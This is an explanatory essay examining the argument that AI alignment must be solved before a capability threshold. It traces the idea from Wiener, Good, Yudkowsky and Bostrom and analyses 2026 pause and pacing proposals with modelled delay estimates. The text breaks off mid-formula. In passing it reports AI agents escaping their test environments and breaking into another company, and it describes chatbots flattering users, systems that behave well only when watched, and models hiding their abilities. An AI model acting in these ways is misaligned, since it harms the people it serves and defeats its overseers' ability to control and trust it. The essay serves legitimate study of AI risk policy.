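# The argument that alignment must be solved before a capability deadline

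## What does the argument claim?

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from doing serious harm. According to one of the field's best-known arguments, AI systems are growing more powerful, and at some level of power a system with the wrong goals could do irreversible damage. Researchers do not yet know how to give such a system the right goals reliably, and they have to find out before AI reaches that level. The philosopher Nick Bostrom summed up this time limit on their work as "philosophy with a deadline".

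People who agree on little else about AI accept some version of this argument. *The Problem* (2025) says that the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that has studied the question for two decades, expect human extinction if anyone builds superintelligent AI with anything like present methods. OpenAI is trying to build very powerful AI and is far more hopeful about the technology, but its *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) says that no one should deploy superintelligent systems without being able to align and control them. In September 2026 the company acknowledged that it did not yet know how to get safely to AI that improves itself and stays aligned (Fortune, 2026). Other experts find the whole scenario implausible. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that opinion on the likelihood of losing control of AI varies greatly because experts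 disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and how people will use them.

### The terms

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend, including when it could get away with doing otherwise. Capability is what the system can do, regardless of its goals.

Chatbots that flatter their users show that an AI system can be capable without being aligned. Someone who asks a chatbot to assess a business plan, and shows that they are proud of it, may get praise for a bad plan. The chatbot may well have the knowledge to find the flaw, in which case the fault lies in its alignment. Training can produce this fault. In one experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, human feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct without making the answers more correct. In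 another, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent could still navigate well, but it ignored the coin and went to the old spot because it had learned the wrong goal.

The definition includes the words about getting away with it because developers judge a system largely by watching it. A system that behaves well only when observed is misaligned, but a test of its behavior may not reveal this. Some writers define alignment more broadly, as agreement with human values or society's norms. Alignment in this broader sense is harder to achieve because people disagree about values.

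Transformative AI is AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, however intelligent the system is. Superintelligence is AI that greatly exceeds the best humans in nearly every intellectual task, though writers set different thresholds. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, author of the essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, counts a system as superintelligent once it is far better than any human expert at basically any cognitive task. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, requires a system to outperform groups of thousands of experts working for years. AI may become dangerous before it meets either definition. Carlsmith expects AI short of full superintelligence to be far beyond humans in some important fields and to raise some of the same difficulties there.

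Recursive self-improvement is AI doing the research that produces the next, more capable AI. It could shorten the time available to solve alignment, because each generation would speed up work on its successor. In 2026 OpenAI wrote that recursive self-improvement with no humans driving it was not happening yet, although its agents could already do some research tasks that would take skilled people several days. Genewein and colleagues note that the process might be slowed because training runs and experiments still take time, energy and money even if AI does all the thinking, and that processes of this type often level off. Automated research could also help with alignment, but according to Fortune, many safety experts worry that progress on alignment would not keep up with the acceleration in everything else.

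### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. AI will cross a threshold of capability beyond which a misaligned system could cause an irreparable catastrophe.
2. The date of the crossing does not wait for safety work.
3. Alignment is distinct work, and researchers can complete it before the crossing.
4. Nobody can correct an alignment failure after the crossing.

The conclusion is that researchers must solve alignment before the capability deadline, the moment when AI becomes powerful enough that an alignment failure could be catastrophic and irreparable. Under Premise 2, this date is exogenous, meaning that the people preparing for it cannot change it. Premise 3 relies on separability, the assumption that researchers can study and solve alignment apart from, and before, building more capable AI.

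Premises 1 and 4 are similar, but someone could accept one and reject the other. Premise 1 is about the damage a misaligned system could do, while premise 4 is about whether people could catch the fault and retrain the system before the damage happens. For instance, dangerous systems might always show small failures first, in time for people to correct them. MIRI says people can't count on this. A system that pursues a goal effectively will tend to treat any attempt to change the goal as an obstacle, so alignment has to hold on what MIRI calls the "first critical try".

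The threshold also depends partly on what people connect the system to. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a loss of control would require sufficient capabilities, a propensity to use them harmfully, and a deployment environment that gives the system the opportunity to do so. The same model is more dangerous with access to cloud computing than in a sealed test environment.

The reasoning also has a gap, because the premises concern what a misaligned system could do, while the conclusion is that alignment must be solved, even though other protections might exist. Carlsmith distinguishes three ways to escape disaster. People can avoid the problem by not building superintelligent agents. They can handle it by building such agents but using them only for restricted tasks or in tightly controlled settings. Or they can solve it, which for Carlsmith means becoming able to use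 the agents' main beneficial abilities safely. Premise 2 rules out avoidance, at least as something the people doing the safety work can bring about, but none of the four premises rules out handling. To show that alignment must be solved, a defender has to add that restrictions will fail against a sufficiently capable system, or that people will not keep them up. Many defenders believe both, but each claim needs its own evidence.

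### What happens when a premise goes

Without the dangerous threshold in premise 1, there is no deadline. Chatbots would still flatter users and agents would still pursue the wrong goals, but companies would fix them as they fix other faulty products. Not every skeptic rejects premise 1. *Are AI existential risks real*, an article from the American think tank Brookings, accepts that protective measures are needed as AI approaches human intelligence, but questions whether the problem is pressing now. That objection is about timing and is compatible with premise 1.

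If premise 2 is false and people can choose the date of the crossing, alignment must still come first, but there is no need to rush, because people can postpone the crossing until alignment is solved. OpenAI takes a similar position on fully autonomous self-improvement, saying that nobody should pursue it "unless and until it can be done safely". Dropping premise 2 therefore changes the practical conclusion from one about researchers, who should hurry, to one about builders, who should wait.

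Premise 3 can fail in two ways. First, alignment may not be separable, so that researchers can learn to align a powerful system only by working on one that is nearly as powerful. Early work would then achieve little, and most of the work would have to be done shortly before the threshold. Second, alignment may be impossible to complete. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) defends this second view, arguing that human values are too underspecified to serve as a target and that no general guarantee is available even for a well-specified one. If that is right, the conclusion requires something impossible. A cautious society would then have to stay below the threshold permanently or protect itself in other ways, and waiting for a solution would delay measures it already needs, such as making institutions more resilient.

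Without premise 4, alignment becomes ordinary engineering, in which people build something, watch it fail and improve it. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI hopes to keep it that way by releasing less powerful versions first and learning from them, to minimize "one shot to get it right" situations. In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) uses the term "just-in-time strategy" for the way societies mostly allow innovation and deal with harms as they appear. This has worked for thousands of inventions for every failure like leaded petrol. Nielsen expects it to work for AI in the short term too, but doubts it will after that, because it assumes that capabilities will grow slowly enough for institutions to adapt.

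### Two finish lines

A simple picture of the argument is a race with two finish lines. Let T_A be the date on which researchers finish alignment and T_C the date on which AI crosses the threshold. Safety requires

T_A < T_C.

Nobody knows either date, so the practical question is how probable it is that T_A comes first.

According to the argument, solving alignment before the deadline is necessary but not sufficient. A method that works on the first dangerous system may fail on a stronger successor, so alignment has to keep improving as capability does. Even careless developers also have to use the method. Carlsmith says that solving the problem, as the essays define it, is compatible with a loss of control not long afterwards. A system that faithfully does what its user intends also doesn't protect against a user who intends harm. Nielsen cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found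 that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to produce a pandemic agent.

Suppose, for example, that alignment needs ten more years of work at the present pace and the capability threshold is six years away. Alignment would then be solved four years too late. There are only three ways to close that gap.

The date can move. A four-year delay is just enough, as long as alignment work continues during it and does not depend on the postponed systems.

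Alignment work can speed up. If it would take ten years at the present pace and the threshold is six years away, it must go 1.67 times as fast, starting today. If the speed-up begins after three years, seven years' work remains with three years left, so the pace must be 2.33 times the present one. If it begins after five years, the pace must be five times the present one. Alignment research must also speed up more than capabilities research. If AI assistants double the pace of all research from today, alignment takes five years but the threshold arrives in three, so the work is still late.

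Alignment also might not need to be finished before the deadline. Failures might be correctable, restrictions on the system might hold, or six years' worth of alignment might be enough.

The two dates also affect each other. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that faster development leaves less time to study systems at each level of capability, so less safety progress has accumulated by the time the next level arrives. A company that brings T_C forward may therefore leave alignment further from completion at T_C than the earlier date alone would suggest.

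In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, the economist Li Gan (2026) models a similar race formally. A regulator caps the monthly chance of catastrophe and also limits how long AI development may take, because a rival would otherwise catch up. In the main scenario, the most advanced model would pose about 57 times the permitted risk if left unprotected. Safety research needs at least 17.2 months to reduce the risk by that factor, even if the laboratory devotes all its computing power to it. Development may last at most 30 months, 18 at full speed plus 12 of permitted delay, so the research can be finished in time. It would miss the deadline if safety research were less than 0.57 times as productive as Gan assumes, even with no computing power set aside for building the model itself. The inputs are forecasters' judgments, and nobody has measured how much danger a month of safety research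 removes, so the result is little guide to whether the real race can be won. It does show that the answer depends heavily on how productive safety research is.

Gan's model also has no single moment at which safety is finished. Danger shrinks as knowledge builds up, and one policy that keeps both promises still leaves an 8 percent chance of catastrophe, compared with 75 percent at full speed. Carlsmith replaces the finish lines with two moving boundaries. The capability frontier is the most powerful AI that a developer has built so far, and the safety range is the most powerful AI that the developer could build safely. The developer must keep the frontier inside the range at all times. Carlsmith argues that this requires ways to make AI safer, ways to detect danger, and the restraint to wait until it is safe to proceed. The two-line picture includes the work of making AI safer but omits detecting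 danger and restraint.

### A strong form and a weak form

How early T_A falls depends on what counts as finished. In its strong form, the argument requires researchers to have solved, by the deadline, every alignment problem that a system beyond the threshold will raise. MIRI comes close to this, since it holds that many of the problems do not appear in weaker systems and that developers will have to get them right with little chance to practice. Carlsmith lists several even stricter standards, including the ability to scale safely to the most powerful AI that could ever exist and safety that lasts forever, but rejects them all as goals for present work. By the same deadline, Carlsmith would settle for much less, namely safe access to the main benefits of a minimal superintelligence, which could then help with whatever came next.

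The weak form is only that some safety work is urgent because it loses its value if it comes late. A test that detects whether a model is hiding its abilities is far more useful before a company connects that model to a power grid than afterwards. This claim does not require that researchers can complete alignment (premise 3), and it needs only a weaker version of premise 4, since a mistake that is very hard to reverse is reason enough to prepare. The date can also be uncertain. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the likelihood, nature and timing of a loss of control unusually ambiguous, but still concludes that managing it could require "substantial advance preparation". Casper and Mindermann (2026), in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, written with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, want investment in safety research so that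 it "keeps pace" with capabilities.

In the invented example, the strong form implies that six years of progress on a ten-year problem is a failure, and that the only sensible response is to move the date or change the pace. Under the weak form, those six years may have been well or badly spent, depending on which parts of the work came first. The international statements support the weak form. Someone who cites them in support of the strong form, or of the halt to AI development that MIRI derives from it, still has to defend premises 3 and 4.

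## Where did the idea of a deadline come from?

In December 1959 Norbert Wiener, the mathematician who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), warned an audience of American scientists that people might not be able to correct their machines in time. He published the lecture as *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener disputed the belief, common at the time, that nothing can come out of a machine except what its makers put in, and that they can therefore step in whenever they like. He cited a checkers program that learned from past games and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of training. People might not work out why such a machine acted as it did until long after it had finished.

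A delay in understanding a machine does no harm when the machine is playing checkers, but when it controls something that matters, criticism of its behavior may come too late to be useful. Wiener concluded that people's understanding of their machines should develop at the same pace as the machines' performance.

Wiener argued that an off switch does not remove the difficulty, because the operator may not know when to use it. He compared the operator to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because the limbs send back no information about their position. The owner of a bottle factory programmed for maximum output could go bankrupt before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. Wiener wrote that if a machine acts so fast and irrevocably that nobody can intervene, people had better be sure beforehand that its purpose is the one they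 really want "and not merely a colorful imitation of it".

*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* traces modern concern about alignment to this passage. The passage contains premise 4, that nobody can correct the failure afterwards, and a reason for it. But in Wiener's version each machine has its own deadline, which falls when someone switches it on, so the owner of the bottle factory can take another year to check the program. Nobody in the article is racing anyone, and a machine can ruin people without being cleverer than they are. "At the same pace" is also a modest standard. It does not require anyone to finish anything, and it is close to the standard in the Singapore Consensus 66 years later.

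### The last invention

The idea that one particular machine would be decisive comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design a better one. Good expected this to cause an "intelligence explosion" that would leave human intelligence far behind. The first ultraintelligent machine would then be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

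In this proviso, Good expected that once the machine was switched on, it would explain to its builders how to control it. He did not ask them to work this out beforehand. The explanation helps only if the machine is already docile.

Good wanted an ultraintelligent machine built soon. His paper opens by declaring that human survival depends on the early construction of one, and he thought it more probable than not that someone would build it within the twentieth century. Another writer had valued the economist John Maynard Keynes at no less than £100 billion to the world. Good proposed that an ultraintelligent machine might be worth a million times as much, although he added that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that its value could be negative.

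In 1998, in autobiographical notes for an award, Good wrote that he now suspected the word "survival" in that opening sentence should be "extinction". He thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over. Nobody read the notes aloud at the ceremony. In *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, the documentary filmmaker James Barrat reports getting a copy from Good's former assistant after Good's death. The notes contain the usual defense of premise 2, which is that rivals will not wait, but they cannot have influenced many of the people who developed the argument in the following decade.

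### Friendly AI before general AI

MIRI also began with the aim of speeding up progress toward AI smarter than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI's history, Yudkowsky realized within about three years that aligning such an AI with human values would be a problem, and the institute turned most of its research to that. It still started from Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, opens with that idea and then gives the institute's aim as reducing the risk of a catastrophe from such an explosion.

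*Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), which Yudkowsky drafted in 2006 for a book that Nick Bostrom co-edited, is the fullest early statement of the argument. Yudkowsky used the name "Friendly AI" for the knowledge of how to create a powerful AI with a chosen goal, and feared that this knowledge would come too late. If AI researchers underestimated what intelligence can do, they would neglect the problem, and the foundations for friendliness would not exist when it became possible to build strong AI. Some people told Yudkowsky that Friendly AI was impossible, but he thought it more likely that the problem was solvable "but no one will get around to solving it in time". His concern was about whether the solution would arrive before the capability, which is the comparison between T_A and T_C.

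Yudkowsky gave two reasons not to leave the problem until general AI is close and its design is known. One is that researchers cannot invent friendliness at the last minute and attach it to a finished design. Neural networks, for instance, had grown powerful through decades of small improvements by people who were not thinking about friendliness, and nobody could easily make them transparent afterwards.

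The other reason is an effect he called first-mover. If AI improves in a sharp jump, the outcome for everyone may depend on whichever system first crosses some threshold. Someone then has to get Friendly AI right on the first attempt, before anyone else builds AI to a lower standard. Yudkowsky's 2022 phrase "first critical try" refers to the same requirement. He could not calculate how likely a sharp jump was, but thought people should prepare for one anyway, because preparing does little harm if no jump comes, while plans that assume slow growth fail catastrophically if one does.

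At this stage Yudkowsky's conclusion was still about research. He reasoned that a small group with enough money can speed up a desirable technology, while slowing a dangerous one takes a political majority and halting one tends to require everybody. He considered unanimity impossible, so the practical course was to finish the theory first.

Critics soon pointed out that a group that did this would probably lose the race. Yudkowsky (2008) replied in a blog post, *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, that people who make this objection are frightened of being beaten, but that their own mistake, followed by "the thud of six billion bodies falling", is not quite real to them. In the comments, Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, summarized Yudkowsky's plan as finding an extremely robust solution to Friendly AI and only then building a powerful general AI. Legg doubted the plan because he thought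 people who work on friendliness without a concrete design would probably miss important things. He also thought that solving friendliness would take longer than building the first powerful AI, so the careful group was unlikely to get there first.

Yudkowsky answered that problems of friendliness are problems of AI design. He argued that they rule out large parts of the space of possible designs, and that someone preoccupied with rivals and time will not see what the problem requires. That may be a good reason to solve friendliness first, but it does not refute Legg's forecast. Another reader observed that if the forecast was correct, "we're all doomed". *Evaluating the feasibility of SI's plan*, another critique of the institute, made the same prediction and added that people would introduce compromises and errors when implementing even a provably friendly design.

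Yudkowsky's answer also fits awkwardly with premise 3. If friendliness is a way of designing AI, researchers can work on it independently of other people's AI projects, but they can hardly separate it from the question of how to build AI.

### Philosophy with a deadline

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these concerns to a much larger audience. Brundage (2015) says in a review that the book moves from how superintelligence might arrive to its dangers and then to strategies. The last chapter is about what people should do now. *Superintelligence 29* summarizes the chapter's argument for an online reading group. The argument begins with a general point about the value of discoveries.

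When a mathematician proves a theorem, someone else would usually have proved it later, so the mathematician's contribution is that people have the theorem sooner. If a special effort produces an answer in year 20 instead of year 30, the effort is worth whatever people gain from having the answer for those ten years.

For many questions in philosophy and mathematics, the gain from an earlier answer is small. They have gone unanswered for centuries, and people or machines in the future will probably be better equipped to answer them. Bostrom quotes a colleague's remark that a Fields Medal, the most famous prize in mathematics, shows that the winner was capable of accomplishing something important but didn't.

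A few questions are different because a decision depends on them. Let T be the year in which someone has to make the decision. Work on such a question has its full value only if it makes the answer arrive before T instead of after it. Suppose the work brings the answer forward from year 30 to year 20. This is very valuable if T is year 25. The effort is wasted if T is year 15, because the answer still arrives too late, or if T is year 40, because it would have arrived in time anyway.

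Bostrom describes questions about AI safety as "philosophy with a deadline." How to give a superintelligence a goal, and which goal to give it, are partly philosophical questions, and their answers lose most of their value once somebody has built the machine without them. He argues that people who could work on either these questions or timeless ones should leave the timeless ones for later.

One member of the reading group disagreed, arguing that philosophy lags behind every other field and that the book's hardest questions concern what "value" even means. But Bostrom sorts questions by when people need the answer, not by academic discipline, so a question in ethics can be as urgent as one in engineering. Still, the list of urgent questions could be very long, because if builders need a correct theory of value before they start, much of moral philosophy must be settled by then.

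Bostrom's practical advice is more cautious than the phrase might suggest. Because so much about AI is uncertain, he recommends projects that look good across many scenarios and moral views, and where extra effort adds a lot of progress. He thinks two kinds of work qualify.

Strategic analysis is mainly the search for crucial considerations, ideas that could substantially change people's plans, for example by showing that something they thought helpful is harmful. Capacity building means bringing together capable people and well-informed donors who take the future seriously and can respond when such an idea turns up. It also means shaping the culture of a young field so that its members share information and change their minds when they should. Technical research on AI safety appears further down, among other measures that may be cost-effective.

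This ranking makes sense for someone who doesn't know which technical problems will matter. A network of thoughtful people is useful whatever they learn, while a proof about the wrong sort of AI may not be. Another member of the reading group questioned the preference for robust projects, since a gamble with a higher expected benefit is normally the better choice. The preference is easier to defend if people tend to overrate their own projects, but that reader said Bostrom did not make this argument.

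The chapter also gives no date. Good had offered one, and it passed without an ultraintelligent machine. Bostrom compares humanity to a crowd of children holding the triggers of a bomb. Nobody needs to know when it might go off for his argument to work, because the argument depends only on the order of events. He advises people with time, talent or money on where to spend them, but he doesn't forbid anybody to build AI before the philosophers have finished. In a 2026 paper, he considered how long it would be worth waiting.

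### Overpopulation on Mars

The best-known objection at the time was that all this work was premature. Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese search company Baidu, told the journalist Alexis Madrigal in 2015 that he did not work on preventing AI from turning evil for the same reason he did not work on "combating overpopulation on the planet Mars". If people settle Mars, overcrowding may become a serious problem there, but nobody can usefully work on it now. *Superintelligence 29* reproduces the interview as an opposing view.

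Ng thought the danger was far away, perhaps hundreds or thousands of years. He pointed out that translation programs had been trained on practically all the parallel English and Chinese text in existence and still translated far worse than people who had seen a fraction of it. He concluded that human learning must work very differently and that human-level AI would need new algorithms. He also said he did not know how to work productively on a problem so distant, and he worried more about the effect of clever machines on jobs.

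In terms of the example above, Ng put T so far in the future that the answers would arrive in time without special effort. He also doubted that effort in 2015 could make them arrive any sooner.

A member of the reading group agreed that technical work is harder before anyone knows what human-level AI will involve, but argued that overcrowding on Mars would show clear signs, while the moment when AI safety research becomes possible might not be obvious and "may occur after the point where it's too late to do ...". This reader suggested that skeptics name in advance the sign that would change their minds, such as an AI passing a particular test of human-like performance, or experts agreeing that human-level AI was a certain number of years off. A skeptic could easily accept this, but it protects people only if the sign comes early enough. If the sign appears five years before the threshold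 and the research takes ten, the research will finish five years too late, even if everyone has behaved reasonably.

Ng's guess about dates looks wrong now, since OpenAI's agents could do some research tasks by 2026. His doubt that people could work productively on alignment has held up better, and some of the evidence comes from MIRI, which disagreed with him. From 2013 to 2018 MIRI concentrated on mathematical problems it considered fundamental to alignment, and from 2017 it also tried approaches closer to engineering. By 2020 its leaders had become pessimistic that any of its existing research directions would produce useful results in time.

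One institute's disappointment does not prove that all early technical work was hopeless. MIRI also counts helping to build the field of alignment research among its achievements. It did this through workshops, funding for groups around the world and an online community, which is the kind of capacity building Bostrom had recommended ahead of technical work.

### From advice to a condition

In 2013, MIRI still treated the deadline as a reason to do research. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), a grantmaker's record of a meeting, Yudkowsky explains that civilization did not seem to be handling AI friendliness by itself, "so our mission: just go do it". MIRI's then executive director said in a talk that the aim was to make sure that by the time people have advanced AI, they also know how to point it in useful directions. Both speakers took the arrival of AI as given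 and wanted safety research to be ready for it.

MIRI's leaders lost confidence in this plan before they publicly replaced it. In 2017 they became more concerned that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon, and by 2020 they doubted that the research would be ready. Yudkowsky wrote in TIME in March 2023 that capabilities were "running vastly, vastly ahead" of alignment, and that nobody was on course to be prepared "in any reasonable time window". Someone who believes this and still accepts the rest of the argument has to conclude that the deadline must be pushed back, because faster research would not be enough.

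MIRI draws that conclusion in its current description of itself. It expects the leading companies to build smarter-than-human AI before anyone solves alignment, and says the only reasonable response is a complete halt to AI development "until such a time as the alignment problem has been solved". The page is undated, but *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* quotes the sentence from it as it stood in September 2026. MIRI's wording is not entirely consistent. On its front page, it asks for a worldwide moratorium on superintelligence only, to last "for as long as necessary", without giving conditions for ending it.

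The sentence keeps the order that Legg had described in 2008, with alignment first and powerful AI second, but applies it to everybody. Yudkowsky's plan had applied only to the people who adopted it, because he thought a general halt would require unanimity, which he considered impossible. By 2025 MIRI was drafting an international agreement to bring about something similar. In the earlier writings, the date in Premise 2 was a fact that researchers had to adapt to, whereas MIRI now wants governments to make the premise false.

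This also changes what happens if the research fails. Under Bostrom's advice, AI arrives anyway, and people are less prepared than they hoped. Under MIRI's condition, the halt continues until alignment is solved, even if that takes a century. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* objects that MIRI's sentence treats alignment as something people can solve once and for all, after which development can safely resume. Even if that objection is wrong, applying the condition would require a test for when alignment counts as solved and someone with the authority to apply it, neither of which MIRI's sentence specifies.

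## Is the date fixed, or do people set it?

The halt MIRI wants is possible only if somebody can delay dangerous AI. Under Premise 2, at least the people doing the safety work lack this power. But a researcher, an AI company, a country and all countries together can move the date by very different amounts.

### Fixed for whom?

Suppose several developers are working toward the threshold, and developer i would reach it on date t_i. The deadline comes when the first of them arrives, so

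T_C = min(t_1, t_2, …, t_n).

A developer in third place can close down without changing this date, and the leader can delay it only until the runner-up's date. If the leader would cross the threshold in month 30 and its nearest rival in month 33, the leader delays the deadline by three months if it gives up permanently. Bringing the date forward is much easier. A leader that finds a way to finish in month 20 brings the deadline forward by ten months for everybody, without needing anyone else's agreement.

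A company can therefore delay for only about as long as its lead lasts, and the leads are short. Dario Amodei, chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models (reposted by StanislavKrym, 2026, in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

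A government can stop every company on its territory at once, so only foreign rivals could continue. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI progress, puts the American lead over China at about four to eight months, but its *How to pace the US frontier* estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Much of China's progress comes from training on the outputs of American models and using algorithms that Americans discovered, so China would slow down if the United States did, which means the dates in the formula are not independent.

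The AI Futures Project thinks international agreements could delay superintelligence by years and potentially decades. If every country with enough chips took part, no outside rival could set the date. In the group's scenario *AI 2040*, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The group presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a forecast. Its researchers still think people cannot prevent superintelligence forever, according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

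A single researcher has almost no direct power over the date, but may persuade someone who has more. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) advises people without technical skills to press the AI companies to slow down, or to lobby California and, after a serious enough incident, the federal government. Jurkovic thinks most of these people are working on plans that will not produce results soon enough.

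So premise 2 is nearly true for someone choosing a research project, and Yudkowsky and Bostrom addressed their early advice to such people. The United States could move the date by a year or so, but no further. For all governments together, the premise is false unless something stops them from agreeing, and people who call the date fixed usually mean that something will stop them.

### Attempts to move it

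In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks from technology, published an open letter called *Pause Giant AI Experiments*. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. They said governments should impose a moratorium if the laboratories did not stop quickly. More than 30,000 people signed, including Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI, and Elon Musk.

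No leading company announced such a pause and no government imposed one. Musk launched his own AI company that July. In November, 28 countries and the European Union signed a declaration on AI risks at Bletchley Park in England, but it did not commit them to slowing down. Within a year of the letter, Google and Anthropic had both released models at about the level of GPT-4. OpenAI's chief executive did say in April 2023 that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, so OpenAI may have unintentionally met part of the request.

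In October 2025, the same institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, which called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for doing it. The statement replaced the six-month time limit with a condition, much as MIRI had. Its supporters ranged from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to the political strategist Steve Bannon, but the leading companies continued their work.

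In the July 2026 letter *Pacing the Frontier*, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI developers asked the American government to support an international effort to build "the technical and governance tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier". This is a smaller request than either of the earlier ones, since it asks for the means of slowing down and leaves open when to use them. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter, according to press coverage collected by The AI Daily Brief.

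OpenAI then stopped some work because of problems with its own systems. Axios reported on August 18, 2026 that the company would pause some reinforcement learning (training by reward) for two weeks. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), it also paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. During the summer, its agents had escaped their test environments and broken into the AI company Hugging Face. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, an analysis for the research organization Forethought, Parrack (2026) estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. A company can evidently stop its largest training runs when it thinks it has to. OpenAI restarted once it had dealt with the immediate fault,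 which required much less than solving alignment.

Amodei (2026) makes more systematic proposals in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September. He argues for pacing, which means slowing capability gains, but not stopping them, so that safety work can keep up. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have been pointless, but that spending an extra year or two on alignment now could greatly reduce the risk. Under his plan, companies would give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

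In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei still calls a halt or pause "both infeasible and undesirable", but proposes American legislation that would require developers to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and admit embedded evaluators. If a model posed an unacceptable risk to the public, the government could block its release, or even its training or internal use. Amodei also wants a speed limit on recursive self-improvement. For perhaps 60 to 90 days after developing a much more capable model, a company could not use it to improve the capabilities of later models.

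Anthropic has begun to do some of this voluntarily. It will observe a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment. It has also put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. (Pretraining is the long first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text.) Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reports that the company has moved more than 100 technical employees from its frontier teams to alignment and related work.

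Some commenters on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the training delay was real. One asked whether Anthropic had finished a round of pretraining and would have spent these weeks on later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false announcement this public would bring out a whistleblower. Nobody outside the company can settle this without seeing how it uses its computers.

Others want much more. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, called in November for a pause until alignment and security are in a much better state.

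### How much time the measures buy

The AI Futures Project estimated the effect of Amodei's measures with a computer model of AI research, described in its *AI Futures Model* (2025). Research speed in the model depends on how much of the coding AI can do, how good AI is at choosing and interpreting experiments (the group calls this "research taste"), and how much computing power is available for experiments. The model follows recursive self-improvement through milestones that include AI that can fully automate AI research and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work.

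*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the group's results. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) separately ran the same model and measured the delay to superintelligence. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026) estimates the effect of a different policy that would let companies use at most 15 percent of their computing power for capabilities research.

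| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's six-week training delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 14-day wait | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60- to 90-day wait | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |
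| 60-day wait | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 15 percent cap from January 2027 | The intelligence explosion | About a year |

Lifland's figures for the waiting periods are medians with wide uncertainty. For the wait of 60 to 90 days, Lifland generously assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A waiting period has a limited effect because research continues with the previous model. Suppose a company needs six units of research to produce each new model. Its present model lets it do one unit a month, and the next three will let it do 1.5, 2 and 3. The next four models then take 6, 4, 3 and 2 months to build, or 15 months in all. If the company has to wait two months before using each new model for research, the first new model still takes 6 months. During the wait that follows, the company does two units of research for the second model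 at the old speed, then does the other four at the new speed in 2.67 months. The second model therefore takes 4.67 months instead of 4. The third takes 3.5 months and the fourth 2.67. The whole sequence takes 16.8 months, so three two-month waits delay the last model by less than two months in total.

In general each wait costs

w(1 − r),

where w is the length of the wait and r is the research speed with the old model divided by the speed with the new one. If the new model would make research only slightly faster, the wait costs almost nothing.

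This formula works only while each model takes longer to build than the wait lasts. If models improve almost continuously, researchers under a 60-day rule are always working with one that is 60 days old. Better models then arrive later, become available for research later still, and so delay the models after them, which means a 60-day wait can delay superintelligence by more than 60 days. The rule therefore has its largest effect when AI is improving fastest, which the AI Futures Project counts as an advantage. People who doubt that AI will improve itself rapidly can accept the rule, since their own forecast implies it would have little effect.

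The training delay does even less, because it leaves the research untouched. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, describes software progress as a matter of trying ideas. Researchers, human or artificial, think of them and write the code, and computers run the tests. One model that Tadepalli uses makes progress proportional to

L^0.55 × C^0.45,

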